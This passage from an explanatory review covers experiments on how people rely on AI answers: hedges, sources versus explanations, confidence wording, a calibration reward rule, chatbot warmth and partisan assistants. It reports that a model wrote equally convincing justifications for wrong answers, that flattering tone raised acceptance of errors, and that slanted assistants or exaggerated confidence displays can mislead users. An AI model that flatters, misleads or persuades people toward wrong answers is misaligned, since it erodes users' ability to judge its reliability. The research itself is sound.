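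This result is better than general doubt would produce. It is also surprising, because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by leading people to check, since a search can reveal a wrong answer even when the hedge that prompted it was random. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

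People in this group were also about as accurate on answers without hedges (74%) as on answers with them (76%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful with all the answers, much as a successful general warning would. The experiment does not show how much more people would gain if hedges appeared mainly on wrong answers.

People who saw the first-person version of the hedges were less willing to use the system again. That might be a sensible response to this system, because people without any AI were at least as accurate as those who saw the hedges, and finished sooner. With a better AI, the same reluctance could lead to fewer correct answers.

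Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, because only the first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly. But people who saw first-person hedges and people who saw impersonal ones did not differ significantly in accuracy, only in how willing they were to use the system. The experiment is good evidence that first-person hedges improve accuracy, but weak evidence that they improve it more than impersonal ones do.

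The same study suggests that self-reports of checking may be unreliable. Participants with the AI said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked a link for only about one-third. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

### Why explanations and sources have different effects

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two other common features of chatbot answers, explanations and links to sources. They told 308 people that an AI called Theta would help them with obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

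The first two columns of figures in the table are the researchers' results. The last two are calculated with the accuracy formula from the theory section for an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming acceptance rates stay the same.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 90% of the time |
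|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.002).

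This is partly because of how the researchers obtained the explanations. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a fluent case for each. Without sources, participants rated the justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong, and these were about equally convincing. The explanations also made people less curious. When the answer was right, 71% of participants had a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation.

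Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate. A convenient link can therefore make checking worthwhile for someone whose opinion of the AI has not changed.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Even for them, checking the sources often failed to reveal the error, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

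Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation for the South America question gave the answer "yes", then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. If the contradictions caused the difference, software that highlights them could make people doubt those particular answers. But it would not flag wrong answers with consistent explanations, which people accepted more often.

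The best format depends on how often the AI is right. At these acceptance rates, sources alone work best for an AI that is right half the time, but adding an explanation helps once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. The last column also shows how little people trusted right answers on these questions, since accepting everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time would beat every format in the table. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. On ordinary questions, people would probably accept more of the right answers.

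### Putting the evidence beside the answer

If few people click on links, a designer can put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Two documents on which the AI had based its verdict were one click away in the same window.

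The researchers randomly varied the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
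| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Share of evidence documents opened | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no clear difference to which verdicts people used, but they led people to open less of the evidence, perhaps because the explanations summarised it. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information.

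Warren and colleagues' experiment cannot show that accessible evidence has powerful effects on decisions, as they conclude, because it had no comparison group without the evidence. Participants used wrong verdicts much less often than Theta's users accepted wrong answers, but they also had an easier alternative, since they could choose "do more research" without committing to anything or doing any research. The experiment is better evidence that people will read documents when they are close at hand, as almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim.

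The certainty percentages influenced people more than they should have. The researchers had made high certainty equally common on right and wrong verdicts, yet people used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. People will follow a confidence signal even when it contains no information, so a developer who adds one has to make sure it is accurate.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

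Researchers can estimate how confident a language model is in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text. A model may state an answer without hedging even when its internal confidence is 55%, and a reader who sees only the answer will probably think the model is much more confident than that.

Steyvers and colleagues tried to correct this by matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this narrowed the gap between users' confidence in the answers and the model's accuracy. Readers can use this wording, unlike random hedges, to judge which answers to doubt, provided that the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

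Choosing an assistant's wording is difficult because readers interpret it in unexpected ways. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how the opening phrase of a model's answer to a trivia question affected how often people would rely on that answer instead of looking it up.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
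| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Almost nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", perhaps because of the "maybe", although someone who is 95% sure can truthfully say she is not 100% sure. "Pretty certain" won far more reliance than "pretty sure", though they mean nearly the same. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 80% is too large for sample size to explain. If an assistant were right 80% of the time when it said "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", people would rely on those answers far too little.

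### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can also train a model to give its confidence as a number. Ordinary training on questions with known answers often rewards the model for a right answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and the model has no reason to admit that it is guessing. One method changes the reward, and works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
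2. A program compares the answer with the known one and records c, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The model receives a reward of c − (q − c)².
4. The training process adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely, then repeats this over many questions.

The squared term is a penalty for misplaced confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its average reward is then

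p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average of 0.36. Stating 100% earns only 0.20, and so does stating 20%. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount cost the model equally.

The rule also discourages deliberately wrong answers given with a stated confidence of zero, because they score zero. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is right, the average score is p², so the answer most likely to be right gives the highest average score.

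A model that is right 80% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by stating 80% for every answer, but this would not help users choose which answers to check. The reward is higher for a model that separates its more reliable answers from the rest, for example by stating 93% for those it usually gets right and 40% for the others. Whether a model can learn to do this depends on how much information it has about its own errors. A model calibrated on the training questions may also be poorly calibrated on a different subject.

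Improving a model's calibration also does not guarantee that users will calibrate their trust in it. In the Wikipedia experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people saw well-calibrated probabilities but still lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was confident. Training can make a stated probability of 70% accurate, but users must still combine it correctly with what they know. A test of such training should therefore measure people's decisions as well as the model's calibration.

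### A friendlier chatbot

An assistant's tone can also affect how much people rely on it, even when the tone is unrelated to accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Half of the chatbot's first answers were wrong. Its tone was neutral for some participants, while others got the same information with emojis, emotional words and an opening of "Amazing question!" Participants could check anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

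The assistant's warmth made no clear difference to whether people checked its answers. Most people were consistent across the six questions, with 82 visiting websites other than AI tools every time and 63 never doing so. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources. These habits may not be typical, because most of those invited dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

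Among people who were otherwise similar on the researchers' measures, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03), and the odds of agreeing with a right answer were about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.06). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to accept any answer. Warmth did not significantly affect people's accuracy, partly because the questions had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

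The same data include a measure close to general doubt. After answering each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who thought it was harder rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones. Overall, they were slightly less accurate (p = 0.03), even though this chatbot was wrong half the time. Some may have rated a question as hard because they had already found conflicting information.

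People who said they knew more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong and did not do clearly worse when it was right. They did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. The number of ordinary websites people visited did not predict their accuracy. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, though they may have differed in other ways.

The researchers also had trouble finding questions that a chatbot would get wrong. They had planned to use a public collection of questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models answered most of them correctly. The researchers therefore wrote five of the six questions themselves, choosing topics on which published sources conflict. This means the experiment tested unusually difficult searches. A chatbot would make fewer errors in ordinary searches, so there would be fewer that users might miss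 because of its warmth.

### Partisan assistants and the case against them

If a friendly tone makes people accept more of what an assistant says, a disagreeable assistant might make them think harder. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, Lai and colleagues report randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from either a neutral or a politically slanted version of GPT-4o. People with the slanted version performed better, engaged more and judged the information with less bias. The benefits were greater when the assistant's politics opposed their own.

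Participants also trusted the partisan assistants less. They gave them too little credit for their help and gave the neutral ones too much. This is perhaps the best experimental evidence that lower trust and better decisions can go together. But the trials varied the assistant rather than people's trust in it. A partisan assistant raises points that a neutral one might leave out, and people may have benefited from hearing them whether or not they distrusted the assistant. The result therefore does not show that making people suspicious of a neutral assistant would help them.

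A serious objection to using bias in this way is that it benefits people who notice the slant and argue with it, while someone who is tired or in a hurry may absorb it. Those who most need a reliable answer would bear most of the harm. People choosing their own assistant might also prefer one that shares their politics, and so lose the larger benefit of hearing the other side. The exaggerated confidence display that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested also improved decisions at the risk of misleading people.

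A defender could reply that a known slant is easier to allow for than a random error. A reader who knows that a newspaper is conservative can discount its editorials, but she can't discount an invented statistic in the same way. This defence works only if the assistant's slant is obvious. It also applies mainly to questions on which people reasonably take sides, since a partisan answer about the dose of a medicine would not be useful.

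Lai and colleagues also tested giving people two assistants whose biases lay on either side of the person's own views. This closed the gap between how helpful people thought the AI was and how much it helped. It also meets part of the objection, because the user can compare the two assistants even though each is still biased. A single assistant might achieve something similar by presenting the best case against its own answer, though the trials did not test this.

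Making an assistant less flattering is easier to defend than making it biased. In the warmth experiment, the neutral chatbot gave users the same facts as the warm one. However, the estimates suggest that a cooler tone would lead people to accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, which could slightly lower their accuracy if the AI is usually right. The better argument for dropping praise such as "Amazing question!" is that it gives users no reason to believe the answer.
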